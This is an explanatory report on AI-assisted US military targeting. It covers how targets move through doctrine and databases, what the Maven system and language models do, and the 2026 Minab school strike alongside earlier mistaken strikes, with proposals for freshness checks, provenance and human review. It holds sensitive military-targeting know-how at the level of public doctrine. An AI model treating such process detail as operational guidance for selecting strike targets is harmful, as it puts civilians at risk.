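# Data-Freshness Checks, Provenance Tracking and Human Review in AI-Assisted Military Targeting

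## How does a place become a military target, and where does AI come in?

Military targeting is the work of choosing what to attack, in what order and with which weapon. In the US armed forces, intelligence analysts, operations officers, weapons specialists and lawyers do most of that work for a commander, who approves the result. Since 2017 the Pentagon has been adding artificial intelligence to the process. Software now combines intelligence, marks possible targets in satellite and drone images, ranks them and suggests which aircraft or missile could strike them, while people approve the strikes.

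Mistaken strikes, including the US missile strike on a primary school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026, have prompted proposals to require that the data behind a target be current, that its origin be traceable, that people review it at set stages, and that the whole decision be recorded. The effect of each requirement would depend on how a place becomes a target.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) describes publicly and in detail how a place becomes a military target. It is the US doctrine for operations in which several services fight under one commander. A companion instruction, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), covers protected places and civilian harm. It has since been replaced by a newer version, so present practice may differ in detail. The United States defines a target as something that performs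 a function for the adversary. NATO's definition is broader, so the United States entered a formal reservation to the alliance's targeting doctrine. A target's function matters at almost every step below, and it can change while a building looks much the same from above.

### From a database entry to a target list

In an invented coastal country, a two-storey concrete building stands at the edge of a naval depot. Ten years ago an analyst concluded from satellite images and intercepted messages that the navy repaired torpedoes there. Six years ago the navy moved out and a trade school moved in, but nobody has told the analyst.

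The analyst's conclusion is stored in a target database. For more than 30 years the main American one has been the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), run by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). Each record has an identification number, coordinates and a five-digit code for the place's function, such as 49630 for a civilian trade school. MIDB also holds the target lists, the no-strike lists and the text of the target folders. It continuously copies its records between hundreds of servers, so errors spread between them too. GAO's *Defense Intelligence* (2020), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, found that the database could not meet current needs. Its AI-powered successor, the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System (MARS), was running about a year late, according to Defense One's *DIA's AI-powered intel repository will be fully operational about a year late* (2024).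 Defense Daily's *DIA's New Military Intelligence Platform Nearing Full Operational Capability* later said MARS would be fully operational in early 2026 and MIDB would retire after that.

Years may pass before anything more happens to the building. Target development begins when a commander planning for war sets objectives, one of which is to stop the enemy's submarines. The commander's intelligence directorate (J-2) identifies what the submarine force depends on: boats, piers, fuel, torpedoes and repair. A database search for torpedo repair turns up the building. An analyst nominates it and opens an electronic target folder, a set of linked web pages with images, coordinates, a description of the building's function, and planning and legal notes. Popular Science's *The Pentagon won't say why its targeting manual was released online* describes rules for citing sources in these folders, which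 should show why a building is, for example, a weapons cache and not a general store. Once the folder meets a set standard, the building joins the list of candidate targets. The Joint Chiefs of Staff consider a target fully developed when there is enough intelligence to meet the operational and legal requirements for attacking it, but their definition sets no maximum age for that intelligence.

The next step is vetting, which is optional. National intelligence agencies check whether the intelligence is accurate, and the Joint Staff's intelligence directorate coordinates the answers from the DIA, the CIA, the National Security Agency and others. The commander asks for vetting when staff run a high risk of mistaking what a place is, or when it may serve civilians as well as the military. The doctrine advises against vetting every target, because that would strain the agencies and draw analysts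 away from the risky cases. The agencies' answers do not limit the commander's authority to strike. Because vetting depends on somebody already having a doubt, a target that looks clear, such as a torpedo workshop beside a naval depot, may well skip it.

During validation, a board or similar body decides whether striking the target would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement, the orders that set out when forces may attack. The staff judge advocate, the commander's lawyer, advises but works largely from what the intelligence staff supply. If the folder describes a working torpedo workshop, the building will pass and go onto the joint target list, or onto the restricted target list if there are conditions on attacking it.

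The no-strike list should prevent this. The regional commander (for the Middle East, the head of US Central Command) is responsible for this list of protected places and should appoint one coordinator to manage it. Staff must check targets against the latest version before an attack. Schools belong to Category I, the most sensitive. But under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's procedure, staff begin the list by searching the target database for protected function codes, so a school still coded as a repair workshop will not come up. Allies, other government departments and the host nation can report protected places, and staff can add them before anyone has verified them, but someone still has to know that the school exists. Analysts should also record each civilian site inside a military base as a separate facility and assume that it has a protected function until they confirm otherwise, but this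 helps only once an analyst has recognised that the site is civilian.

### From the target list to the damage report

Component commanders, who lead the air, land and sea forces, nominate targets for a given period. Staff merge the nominations into one ranked list for the joint force commander, the officer in charge of the whole operation. Specialists match each target with a weapon and an aiming point, and certified analysts estimate the civilian harm. The analysts work out how far the weapon's effects could reach, look for protected places inside that area and, if they find any, try a different weapon, fuse or aiming point. If the risk remains, they estimate casualties using population-density tables. If the estimate is above the limit for that operation, the decision goes to the Secretary of Defense or the President.

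The images used for such an estimate should be no more than 90 days old. The commander may extend this to 180 days if intelligence shows no sign of change in the protected places nearby, but there will also be no sign of change if nobody has looked. The Joint Chiefs of Staff add in a footnote that the 90-day rule sets no refresh standard for databases. The images of the target's surroundings will therefore be fairly recent, while the database entry on torpedo repair may be ten years old. The estimate will not count the pupils because the records show no civilians in the building, though an alert analyst might still notice a playground or a crowd at the gate.

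There are a few more chances to catch a mistake. Before the commander approves the list, the intelligence agencies should be able to raise their concerns again, especially if much time has passed since validation, although the doctrine's example is the loss of an intelligence source, not a change in the building's use. Component staffs then assign aircraft or missiles and issue the orders. The unit plans the mission, and the staff confirm that the target still serves the objectives and that its location is right. If it becomes apparent that the target is no longer lawful, they must cancel or suspend the attack. A pilot overhead might see teenagers with schoolbags, but when a cruise missile flies to stored coordinates, nobody has that view unless another sensor is covering the target.

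After the strike, intelligence staff assess the damage and any civilian harm, then recommend whether to attack again. Their approved reports can update the databases automatically.

### Targets prepared in advance and targets of the moment

All of this is deliberate targeting, in which staff prepare the target in advance, sometimes years in advance, and either schedule the strike or hold it ready. Dynamic targeting handles targets that appear during current operations, usually within the present 24 hours, such as a missile launcher leaving a tunnel. Sensor operators and analysts find the object, fix its identity and position, and track it. Operations staff then validate it, check the restrictions, estimate civilian harm and choose a weapon, and a commander or delegate decides whether to strike. If they approve, forces engage the target and assess the result. The whole process may take hours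 or only minutes.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff want the same general rigour in deliberate and dynamic targeting, but accept less detail when a target must be struck quickly. Staff must still check the target against the no-strike list. In an emergency, forces can attack a protected site without first moving it from the no-strike list to a target list if they are taking fire from it, or if it poses an urgent threat and intelligence confirms it is in military use. The working procedures are in ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Dynamic Targeting* (2022), which is not public, so outsiders cannot tell how much checking is possible in the time available.

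Planners of a scheduled strike may be relying on stale evidence, but they have time to question everything and can easily order a new image. The crew following the launcher has live video, so they are more likely to mistake a fuel truck for a launcher and have no time for anyone to point out the error. The doctrine's "unscheduled" targets can combine an old record with very little time, because they are already on a target list but not in the day's plan until something changes and staff decide to strike.

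### What Maven does

The main software for this work is the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. It grew out of Project Maven, which began in 2017 with computer vision for drone footage. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a single map-based screen that replaces many separate systems. At US Central Command, it drew on 179 data sources in 2024. The system is meant to reduce the time analysts spend gathering data. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, recalls them spending 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it.

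Maven is first used during collection, when its computer-vision models search satellite and drone images and put a yellow box around anything that looks like a possible target. People confirm or correct the labels. To help choose a weapon, the software ranks the available aircraft and other strike assets by time to target, distance and fuel. A user can order the strike and watch the result on the same screen. Accounts of target selection are vaguer. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that commanders using Maven with Claude, Anthropic's language model, can generate lists of targets by type, rank them by importance, and have the system read damage reports and produce new lists within minutes.

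Unlike computer vision, a language model lets an analyst ask a question in ordinary words and get an answer drawn from both documents and detections. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told the journalist Katrina Manson that such models take in thousands of detections, find patterns over time and help analysts work out an enemy's intentions and possible responses. An unnamed official at the agency credited them with a fivefold gain in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. Claude was the first model to do this in Maven, and US forces used it there during the 2026 war on Iran. Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out that year over limits on the model's use, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to move away from it within six months. CSIS left open which company's model would replace it.

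Maven is a decision-support system that collects, ranks and recommends, while a person decides. That keeps it largely outside Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapon systems. Maven does not settle whether a target is lawful, and neither CSIS nor Klare describes it as testing whether a target record has gone out of date. A language model summarising the folder on the invented building would write a fluent paragraph about torpedo repair. It could do better if it also had a recent image or the school's website, and if somebody had set it to look for contradictions. Software is well suited to that comparison, which is one reason not to treat AI only as a source of error here, but it needs access to those sources. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warned in 2018, using weather data as their example, that automated feeds could lead to decisions based on "inaccurate or expired information".

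### How fast it goes

In the first 24 hours of the war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets, or about one every 86 seconds. According to CSIS, that was ten times what was possible before the system existed. Klare reports that the White House counted more than 13,000 targets over the first 38 days, or roughly 340 a day.

These figures measure striking and are easily misread as measuring review. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. CSIS reports only that Maven helped to strike them. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* describes officials developing possible Iranian targets over several years, with hundreds of locations reportedly added to the lists in the last weeks before the war. If software proposed the targets that day, every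 check had to be done within hours. If it mostly sorted existing records, people could have checked them beforehand without time pressure, and the concern becomes how old the records were. Public evidence does not show how much of each took place. The second seems more likely for fixed buildings, since staff normally prepare those targets in advance.

In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of the targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. CSIS holds that the system speeds up decisions without loss of rigour, but its figures cover speed and headcount, and a wrong record in an exercise can't lead to a strike on a real school. A team of 20 is also less likely than one of 2,000 to include someone who remembers that the navy moved out.

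### Where the four requirements would apply

A data-freshness check would require the evidence behind a target record, not just the record's last edit, to be newer than a set limit unless a named person signs a waiver. It should run at validation and again just before final approval, since months can pass between the two. For a moving target, it would have to run on the live sensor data.

Provenance tracking would label every piece of data with its source, its date and a history of who or what changed it. This has to start with the first database entry, because a later analyst cannot reliably reconstruct why a colleague wrote "torpedo repair". It also has to continue through every summary or ranking that software produces.

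Mandatory human review would require named people to examine the underlying evidence at set stages and record why they accept or reject it. People already take part in validation and approval, so the requirement would change vetting and dynamic targeting more. Commanders can currently skip vetting, and in dynamic targeting the review would have to fit between tracking the object and firing at it.

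A decision record would preserve the data, software output, human judgments and approvals that led to a strike, so that others could audit them afterwards. It would cover the period from an analyst's nomination of the building through the damage assessment, when staff may first learn of the trade school.

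## What have mistaken strikes shown about old data and missed warnings?

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war on Iran, US cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The school stood beside a Revolutionary Guard navy base and had once been part of the base. US target data still classified the building as military, as in the invented example of the trade school beside the naval depot.

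The Pentagon had not published its inquiry into the strike by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran War Was Betrayed by AI* (2026). Most public information about the cause comes from unnamed officials and people briefed on the inquiry. They agree that old data was at fault, but several news organisations may have talked to the same few people, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

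The evidence about who fired is firmer and points to the United States. The New York Times (2026) verified a video of a Tomahawk missile hitting the naval base that day, and the United States is the only country in the war that uses Tomahawks. An American official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that a strike had hit the site of the school. President Trump at first blamed Iran.

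The number of dead is less certain. In March, Iranian officials put it at 175 or more, most of them children, according to The New York Times. Iranian state media reported 182 dead, 168 children and 14 adults, according to *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* by CNN's Cohen. In September, the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). A separate UN communication in July cited information that at least 168 people had died. Since 168 appears both as the number of children and as the total, someone may have confused the two.

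### A school with a military label

Satellite images from 2013 show the school building and the naval base in a single compound, while images from 2016 show a fence between them and a separate entrance for the school, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Amnesty International, cited by Air Force Times, also dates the dividing wall to between 2013 and 2016. The New York Times found that the watchtowers had been removed, three public entrances opened, a sports field painted on the asphalt and the walls painted blue and pink. Nobody has established exactly when lessons began, but by 2026 the school had been open for several years and had its own website.

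Even so, the "target coding" that the Defense Intelligence Agency passed to US Central Command, the headquarters running the war, still marked the building as a military target, people briefed on the inquiry told The New York Times. Officers there used the old data to create the coordinates for the strike. In March, investigators did not yet know whether the agency had newer information that it failed to send.

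One analyst had noticed the change and flagged it in a digital intelligence tool in 2019, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation that The Decoder summarises. That tool had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. A CNN source described what is probably the same episode, saying that a separate surveillance tool had picked up the changes but the findings never got into the database.

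Other people reviewed the building several times without changing the record. The published accounts do not describe what those reviewers did. They may have confirmed that the naval base was still in use, which was true, or that the entry had no blank fields. Such a review can do harm because it can give an old conclusion a recent date. The school's record would then look up to date to anyone sorting by "last reviewed".

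The Decoder, citing The New York Times, reports that the images used were seven years old. They would therefore date from about 2019, some three years after the fence went up, and should have shown a separate compound. So outdated images can't fully explain the mistake. Someone also needed to look at the images and check again what the building was for.

Whether staff broke a rule on image age also depends on which step they used those pictures for. Using them to estimate civilian harm would have far exceeded the 90-day limit in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's 2015 procedure, or whatever limit has replaced it. But that limit did not cover the target record, so staff may have broken no such rule if they used the pictures only to support that record.

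Neglect of this kind seems to have been common. The Decoder reports that American target data for Syria in the mid-2010s was sometimes 10 or 20 years old. The main database relies heavily on people entering changes by hand, and there were too few people to do it. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven, said that targeting had become a moribund career field over two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 it was hard to find anyone to do the work. Iran's navy had also been a low priority. According to The New York Times, the Defense Intelligence Agency had concentrated on Iranian missiles, China and North Korea. When the navy became one of the main targets of a war, planners needed target data on its buildings quickly.

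### The warnings

Central Command's officers should check the data that intelligence agencies send them and update old data with recent images from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. In March, officials told The New York Times that they could not yet explain why nobody had done so in this case.

Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform had built-in alerts that prompted users to re-verify old intelligence, The New Arab reports, citing CNN's 7 July story. Senior commanders approved the strikes despite the alerts, including the one that hit the school. Two of the sources attributed this to "expediency" in the rush to supply targets at the start of the war and believed that it contributed directly to the mistake, Cohen reports.

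If that is right, the military already had a kind of data-freshness check. It detected the old data and alerted someone, but it could not force anyone to stop.

It matters whether the commanders saw warnings about individual targets or about the database as a whole. According to Common Dreams' account of the CNN story, senior officials received messages about the intelligence behind the target list, and the warnings concerned the whole database of targets in Iran. An officer who receives an alert on a single record can recheck that building, but a message that the database is badly out of date leaves the officer with many buildings to check and no idea where to begin. Both kinds of warning may have existed.

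The number of alerts also matters, but it is not public. If nine targets in ten had one, commanders would have had to postpone much of the opening attack or ignore almost every alert, and staff would soon have learned to click past them. If only one target in ten had one, commanders could fairly easily have set those targets aside for a week, and going ahead would look much worse. The New Arab reports that analysts could not update all the information before the strikes began, which suggests a large backlog.

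Officials told The New York Times that people sometimes do not verify information in a fast-moving situation such as the opening days of a war. This is a weak excuse at Minab. The United States and Israel chose the day the war began, the building could not move, and no report describes an urgent threat from it. Planners could have struck the base and left the doubtful building next to it for later. They lacked enough analysts to check every target on the list by the chosen date, which is more a problem of planning than of speed in combat.

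Two other checks may have failed, though the evidence on both is thin. The first is vetting, which is optional. Central Command reviewed its targets before operations against Iran, but The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether the command also asked for vetting. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a new campaign. If Central Command skipped it, the agencies lost their chance to object. But if the agencies did vet the target, they looked at the folder and missed the school, and making vetting compulsory would have changed nothing unless they also did it differently.

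The other is the no-strike list. A former Pentagon official told TribLive that people there knew the list was out of date and that work to update it stopped when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office responsible. No account shows whether the school was on the list. Because the database coded the school as a naval facility, someone would have had to add it by hand.

### What the UN mission found

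The UN's fact-finding mission went further than the American officials. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime, and no evidence that anyone was using the school for military purposes, according to Reuters' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026). The mission also rejected the idea that missiles meant for the base had gone astray, according to Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026), published by the campaigning site Antiwar.com. In the mission's view, the missiles hit the building US forces had aimed at, which is much more consistent with a false target record than with a faulty missile.

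The mission judged the failure to verify the target to be reckless, meaning that US forces acted while "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". The alerts that CNN's sources described would strongly support this finding if they covered this building and the officers approving the strike saw them. The mission's own evidence about the cause seems weaker. In the passage that Anzalone quotes, the mission cites "credible civil society organizations" as agreeing that outdated intelligence was the most likely explanation, but those organisations had no more access to the Pentagon's files than the mission did. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, argues that the mission could have said more to make its case convincing.

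According to Reuters, the mission found that the United States had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, and had not verified it sufficiently. The officials who spoke to The New York Times and CNN described an old record of a naval facility and did not mention a commander. Both accounts could be true. Somebody may have received a recent tip about a person and matched it to a building that nobody had looked at for years. The target folder would then have contained one recent piece of evidence and one very old one, and a check that looked only at the newest date would have passed it. The check would have to examine the evidence that the commander was there separately from the evidence that the building was military.

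### What Maven did and did not do

Klare reports that senior US officials have acknowledged that the Pentagon used the Maven Smart System in this campaign to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons. That does not establish that Maven was used to select the school. More than 120 Democrats in the House of Representatives asked the Pentagon on 12 March whether it was. Central Command declined to comment, citing the inquiry, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

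The allegation comes from a Bloomberg investigation, summarised by EconoTimes, that drew on interviews with people involved in the internal review. By their account, military records still labelled the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and Maven recommended attacking it on the first day. Some Central Command staff put too much confidence in the software's recommendations. The software had also cut the work on proposed target lists from hours to minutes. Civilian-harm specialists did not assess the site, which Bloomberg linked partly to staff cuts. Bloomberg did not report that Maven ordered or carried out the attack.

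Others have denied that the software was to blame. Officials told The New York Times in March that the error was unlikely to have come from new technology and probably reflected a common human failing in wartime. They added that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who took the same view. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The retired general David Petraeus believes that a person made the final decision, but this was his opinion, not a finding of the inquiry. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says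 he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026).

These accounts conflict less than they appear to in the headlines. Maven almost certainly did not create the military label, because the label dates from when the building was part of the base, and Project Maven began only in 2017. According to Bloomberg, Maven carried the label forward and put the site on a list shown to busy people. Some of them may have assumed that somebody had already checked the sites on the list. Palantir can therefore be right that the software worked as designed, even if Bloomberg's sources are also right that relying on it made the error harder to see.

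The strike would probably have happened without Maven, since the record was in the database and the base next door was an obvious target. But compiling a target list by hand takes hours, during which an officer might have opened the folder and wondered about the playground. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* objects to the phrase "human error" for a related reason, arguing that targeting software shapes how people process intelligence and reach decisions. That is a fair general point, but the strongest evidence against the software at Minab is a second-hand account of what unnamed people think their colleagues trusted. Nobody has published the screen, the ranking or the log that would settle the question.

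Software might also have prevented the strike. Semafor reports that satellite images can be compared to look for possible changes, but that it is unclear whether anyone requested such a comparison. Some targeting experts have suggested automatically checking targets against public sources such as Google Maps and referring any contradiction to a person. The school had a website and a painted sports field, which should have made it easy for such a check to identify.

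### Would a stricter check have saved the school?

At Minab, the 2019 note was not linked to the target database, and there was no way for an alert to delay a strike. Alerts, repeated reviews and Central Command's duty to verify what it received were already in place, but all of them failed.

Linking the systems would have been the easiest remedy. If the analyst's note had appeared on the target record in 2019, the agency would have had almost seven years in peacetime to settle the matter. Somebody would still have had to read the note and decide whether to change the function code, but an unresolved contradiction on the record itself is much harder to miss than a note in another program.

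A hard stop, which blocks a target until somebody supplies new evidence or signs a waiver, would probably have caught the error too, depending on how people satisfied it. An analyst who opens a new image expecting a naval compound will see walls, a yard and several buildings, and may well confirm the old label. Semafor points out that without comparing current pictures with older ones, reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt that the area was military. So the rule would have had to require a comparison with the images used for the original label, or a search for what the building was now, either of which would very likely have exposed the school.

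Commanders who pass over warnings to save time may also sign waivers to save time. If one officer can sign for several hundred targets at once, the hard stop is little more than a warning that takes longer to dismiss. Requiring a separate signature for each building would at least have forced someone to name this building. A few officers would probably have balked, but that is a guess about people under heavy pressure from above.

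### Belgrade, 1999

Old data has led to mistaken American strikes before, without the use of AI. On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign over Kosovo, a US bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese citizens. The CIA had wrongly identified the building as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency.

George Tenet, then the CIA's director, explained the error to the House intelligence committee that July. An intelligence officer had the arms agency's street address and estimated its position by comparing addresses on neighbouring streets, a method too imprecise for aiming bombs. The real headquarters was about 300 metres away. The military and intelligence databases that should have revealed the mistake still showed the Chinese embassy at the address it had left in 1996. China did not accept the explanation.

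Tenet told Congress that "database maintenance is one of the basic elements of our intelligence effort" and that it had suffered as the workforce was stretched, The New York Times recalled after Minab. The military planners had assumed that the CIA had verified the site. One intelligence officer doubted that the building was the arms agency and raised the question with colleagues before the strike, but the mission went ahead.

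The existing check against the list of protected places failed because the embassy's entry was three years out of date, and repeating the check would not have helped. A strict rule on refreshing the list would have caught the error, since the embassy's new address was no secret. Satellite pictures showed no flag or other sign that the building was an embassy, so a rule requiring fresh images of the target would have made no difference. The error was harder to spot in images in Belgrade than in Minab, where a playground was visible from above.

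The planners had no way to see how the coordinates had been derived. They received a precise point on a map, which is easy to mistake for an accurate one. If the record had stated "estimated from street numbers", a targeting specialist would probably have sent it back. This is the clearest case for provenance tracking among the four strikes.

### Kunduz, 2015

Unlike in the other strikes, the protected-site data was correct and recent when US forces attacked the hospital in Kunduz, in northern Afghanistan. Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), the medical charity that ran the hospital, had sent its coordinates to the US military days before the attack, and the hospital was on the no-strike list. On 3 October 2015, an American AC-130 gunship fired on it for about half an hour, killing 42 people.

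General John Campbell, the US commander in Afghanistan, summarised the military's inquiry that November, and US Central Command released a redacted report the following April. Afghan forces had asked for a strike on a government intelligence building that the Taliban had seized. The gunship had taken off early to help troops in an emergency, without the normal briefing or the no-strike list. Its electronic systems then failed in flight, so the crew could not send video or receive messages that might have supplied the missing information.

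The crew then moved away from the city to avoid a missile threat. From there, the coordinates for the intelligence building directed their sensors to an open field. The crew looked for the nearest large building that matched the description they had received and found the hospital, about 400 metres from the intelligence building. When the aircraft returned to its original orbit, the coordinates pointed to the correct building, but by then the crew was sure the hospital was the target and trusted the description over the coordinates.

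The military had one more chance to prevent the attack about a minute before firing, when the crew gave its headquarters at Bagram Airfield the coordinates of the building it was about to attack. The coordinates matched the hospital's on the no-strike list, which the headquarters had, but nobody there noticed. MSF telephoned the military during the attack, but the officers who handled the call did not understand what was happening until the gunship had stopped firing.

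A data-freshness check would not have flagged anything here. Headquarters lacked an automatic check of the radioed coordinates against the no-strike list. Software can do this in well under a second, and it would almost certainly have caught the error if somebody had typed in the coordinates and had the authority to tell the crew to hold. Instead, headquarters relied on a tired officer recognising a string of digits in the middle of the night. A rule against flying without the list would also have helped, though crews answering an emergency call are the most likely to get an exception.

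### Kabul, 2021

In the mistaken US strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021, nobody relied on an old record. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at the city's airport. US forces were expecting another attack and had intelligence that the attackers would use a white Toyota Corolla. They followed one by drone for about eight hours, then fired a missile at it in a family courtyard. The missile killed the driver, Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation, and nine members of his family. Seven of the ten dead were children.

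Lieutenant General Sami Said, the US Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike and presented his findings that November. He found no violation of law and blamed a combination of execution errors, confirmation bias and breakdowns in communication. Confirmation bias is the tendency to interpret new evidence as support for what one already believes. The watchers started with a real warning about a white Corolla, a very common car in Kabul. Everything the driver did afterwards, including stopping at buildings and loading containers that in fact held water, looked to them like the work of a bomber.

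The drone's video was live, and about two minutes before the launch it showed a child at the scene. Said judged that the child was easy to see afterwards for someone who knew where to look, but not at all obvious to people watching in real time. The existing check, in which a group of trained people studied the video before the strike, therefore failed for a reason unrelated to the age of the evidence.

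Nobody in the strike cell had the job of arguing that the car was not a threat. Said recommended better information sharing, a review of how staff look for civilians before a strike, and procedures to counter confirmation bias, including having someone in the room to challenge the prevailing view. That person might have asked who owned the car or the building where the day began, and eight hours was long enough to find out that an aid organisation worked there. It is less certain that the answer would have reached the right people, given the communication failures Said described. In the last two minutes there would have been no time for research, and the only useful check would have been a second person watching only for children.

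## What do the law and existing military rules already require?

The law of armed conflict already requires attackers to verify their targets, but it sets no maximum age for the evidence. The main text is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Under Article 57, anyone who plans or decides on an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is military. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian. Lawyers call these steps feasible precautions.

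Under Article 52, a building is a lawful target only if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action, and if destroying it offers a definite advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". This depends on the building's role on the day of the attack. If the navy moved out six years ago, having once repaired torpedoes there does not make the building a lawful target.

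When Britain and several other countries ratified the Protocol, they said "feasible" means practicable or practically possible in the circumstances, taking humanitarian and military considerations into account. By that definition, more is feasible for a headquarters planning to hit a fixed building on a date it chooses, which can nearly always order a new image first, than for a platoon under fire, which can do little more than look.

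If attackers are unsure whether a place that normally serves civilians is in military use, the Protocol also requires them to presume that it is not. It lists schools among its examples of such places. The presumption applies only when there is doubt, and an officer who opens a record marked "naval facility" would see no reason for any. Freshness alerts therefore matter legally, because a warning that nobody has confirmed the record for years is arguably a reason for doubt.

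### The American position

The United States signed the Protocol in 1977 but never ratified it. Iran hasn't ratified it either, so the treaty does not govern the war between them. The war is still governed by customary law, the rules that bind all states because states generally follow them as legal obligations. In its *Law of War Manual*, the Pentagon gives its own view of those rules and accepts a duty to take feasible precautions to verify targets.

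Until 2023, the Pentagon's Law of War Manual said that customary law contained no presumption of civilian status. Since a revision that July, commanders must presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. This is close to the rule in Additional Protocol I, but it makes relying on bad data easier to justify. A commander could satisfy the American wording with an old function code that lists a site as military, even if a more sceptical reader would doubt the record, though the manual also calls for decisions in good faith.

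The manual is the department's legal opinion, and the department can rewrite it without asking Congress.

### Breach, honest mistake or crime?

A government can break the law of war through an honest but careless mistake, even if no one commits a war crime. The nearest precedent for Minab is a 2004 ruling by the claims commission that Eritrea and Ethiopia set up after their war. In June 1998, Eritrean aircraft trying to bomb the airport at Mekele, in Ethiopia, had hit a school and the neighbourhood around it. The commission did not find that Eritrea had meant to hit civilians, but it held Eritrea liable for failing to take all feasible precautions. Eritrea had not joined the Protocol, so the commission treated Article 57 as customary law.

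The Belgrade embassy strike supports the opposite conclusion, at least on criminal blame. A committee advising the prosecutor of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia described the duty to verify as "high but not absolute" and said a commander must set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating intelligence on targets. But it thought neither the aircrew nor senior leaders should be held criminally responsible, because another agency had given them false information. If that reasoning applied at Minab, officers at Central Command could blame the Defense Intelligence Agency, and its analysts could answer that they did not order the strike.

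American practice has been similar. The US military's inquiry into the attack on the Kunduz hospital concluded that some of those involved had broken the law of armed conflict. General Joseph Votel, then head of Central Command, said it was not a war crime because they had hit the hospital unintentionally. Sixteen people received administrative punishments, and nobody faced criminal charges.

Some lawyers think the Minab strike was worse than a mistake. In the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), the researcher Marta Bo accepts that failing to take precautions is not in itself a war crime, but says a gross failure to verify can be evidence of intent, knowledge or recklessness. Bo finds the failure at Minab so obvious, and the result so foreseeable, that it would be hard to deny that the people who prepared the strike at least consciously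 accepted the risk. The evidence available when Bo wrote, in March, seems too weak for that conclusion, because people who believe a false label may be careless without being aware of any risk. The later reports of alerts make Bo's argument considerably stronger, but only against officers who saw the alerts.

Woodcock and Dorsey (2026) argue in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* that using information known to be outdated is "arguably not a genuine accident" but reckless disregard for civilians. They rely partly on a former Defense Intelligence Agency analyst who said in a Sky documentary that colleagues routinely warned their seniors that records had gone years without review, but that the leadership considered the state of the database acceptable. If this is true, the agency knew it had a general problem.

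But most of the people who knew were not the ones who approved the strike. Woodcock and Dorsey ask whether commanders "knew or should have known" of the risk, which combines two different accusations. If a commander should have known, that is a good reason to find that the United States failed in its duty to verify, but it amounts to negligence, which is normally not enough for a war crime.

Recklessness lies in between, and courts differ on it. In 2003, the Yugoslavia tribunal held in the case of the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić that recklessness could be enough for the crime of attacking civilians, but negligence could not. The International Criminal Court's statute covers intentional attacks on civilians, and many lawyers read it as excluding recklessness. Neither the United States nor Iran belongs to that court. The UN mission's finding of a war crime at Minab therefore rests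 on disputed facts and on a legal standard that Washington would probably reject.

On the public evidence, a breach of the duty to verify looks likely. Planners had time to check the building, and one recent picture examined with an open mind would very probably have been enough. A crime is much harder to establish because it would depend on who saw which warning, and the Pentagon has not released the records that would show this.

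### Can speed change what is feasible?

Woodcock and Dorsey's more original worry is that fast software will lower the legal standard itself. They cite reports that US forces struck about 5,000 targets in the first 96 hours of the war, or one every 69 seconds, and that xAI's language model Grok generated 2,000 of those targets. They also cite a Pentagon ambition to generate up to 1,000 targets an hour. If everyone works at that pace, a reasonable commander may come to mean one who spends a few seconds on each target, and careful checking will begin to look impracticable.

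This is a real danger for targets that appear suddenly. The argument should fail for fixed buildings, because a headquarters that chooses its own pace can hardly claim it lacked time. No treaty states this explicitly, but the Belgrade committee's insistence on an effective intelligence system supports it.

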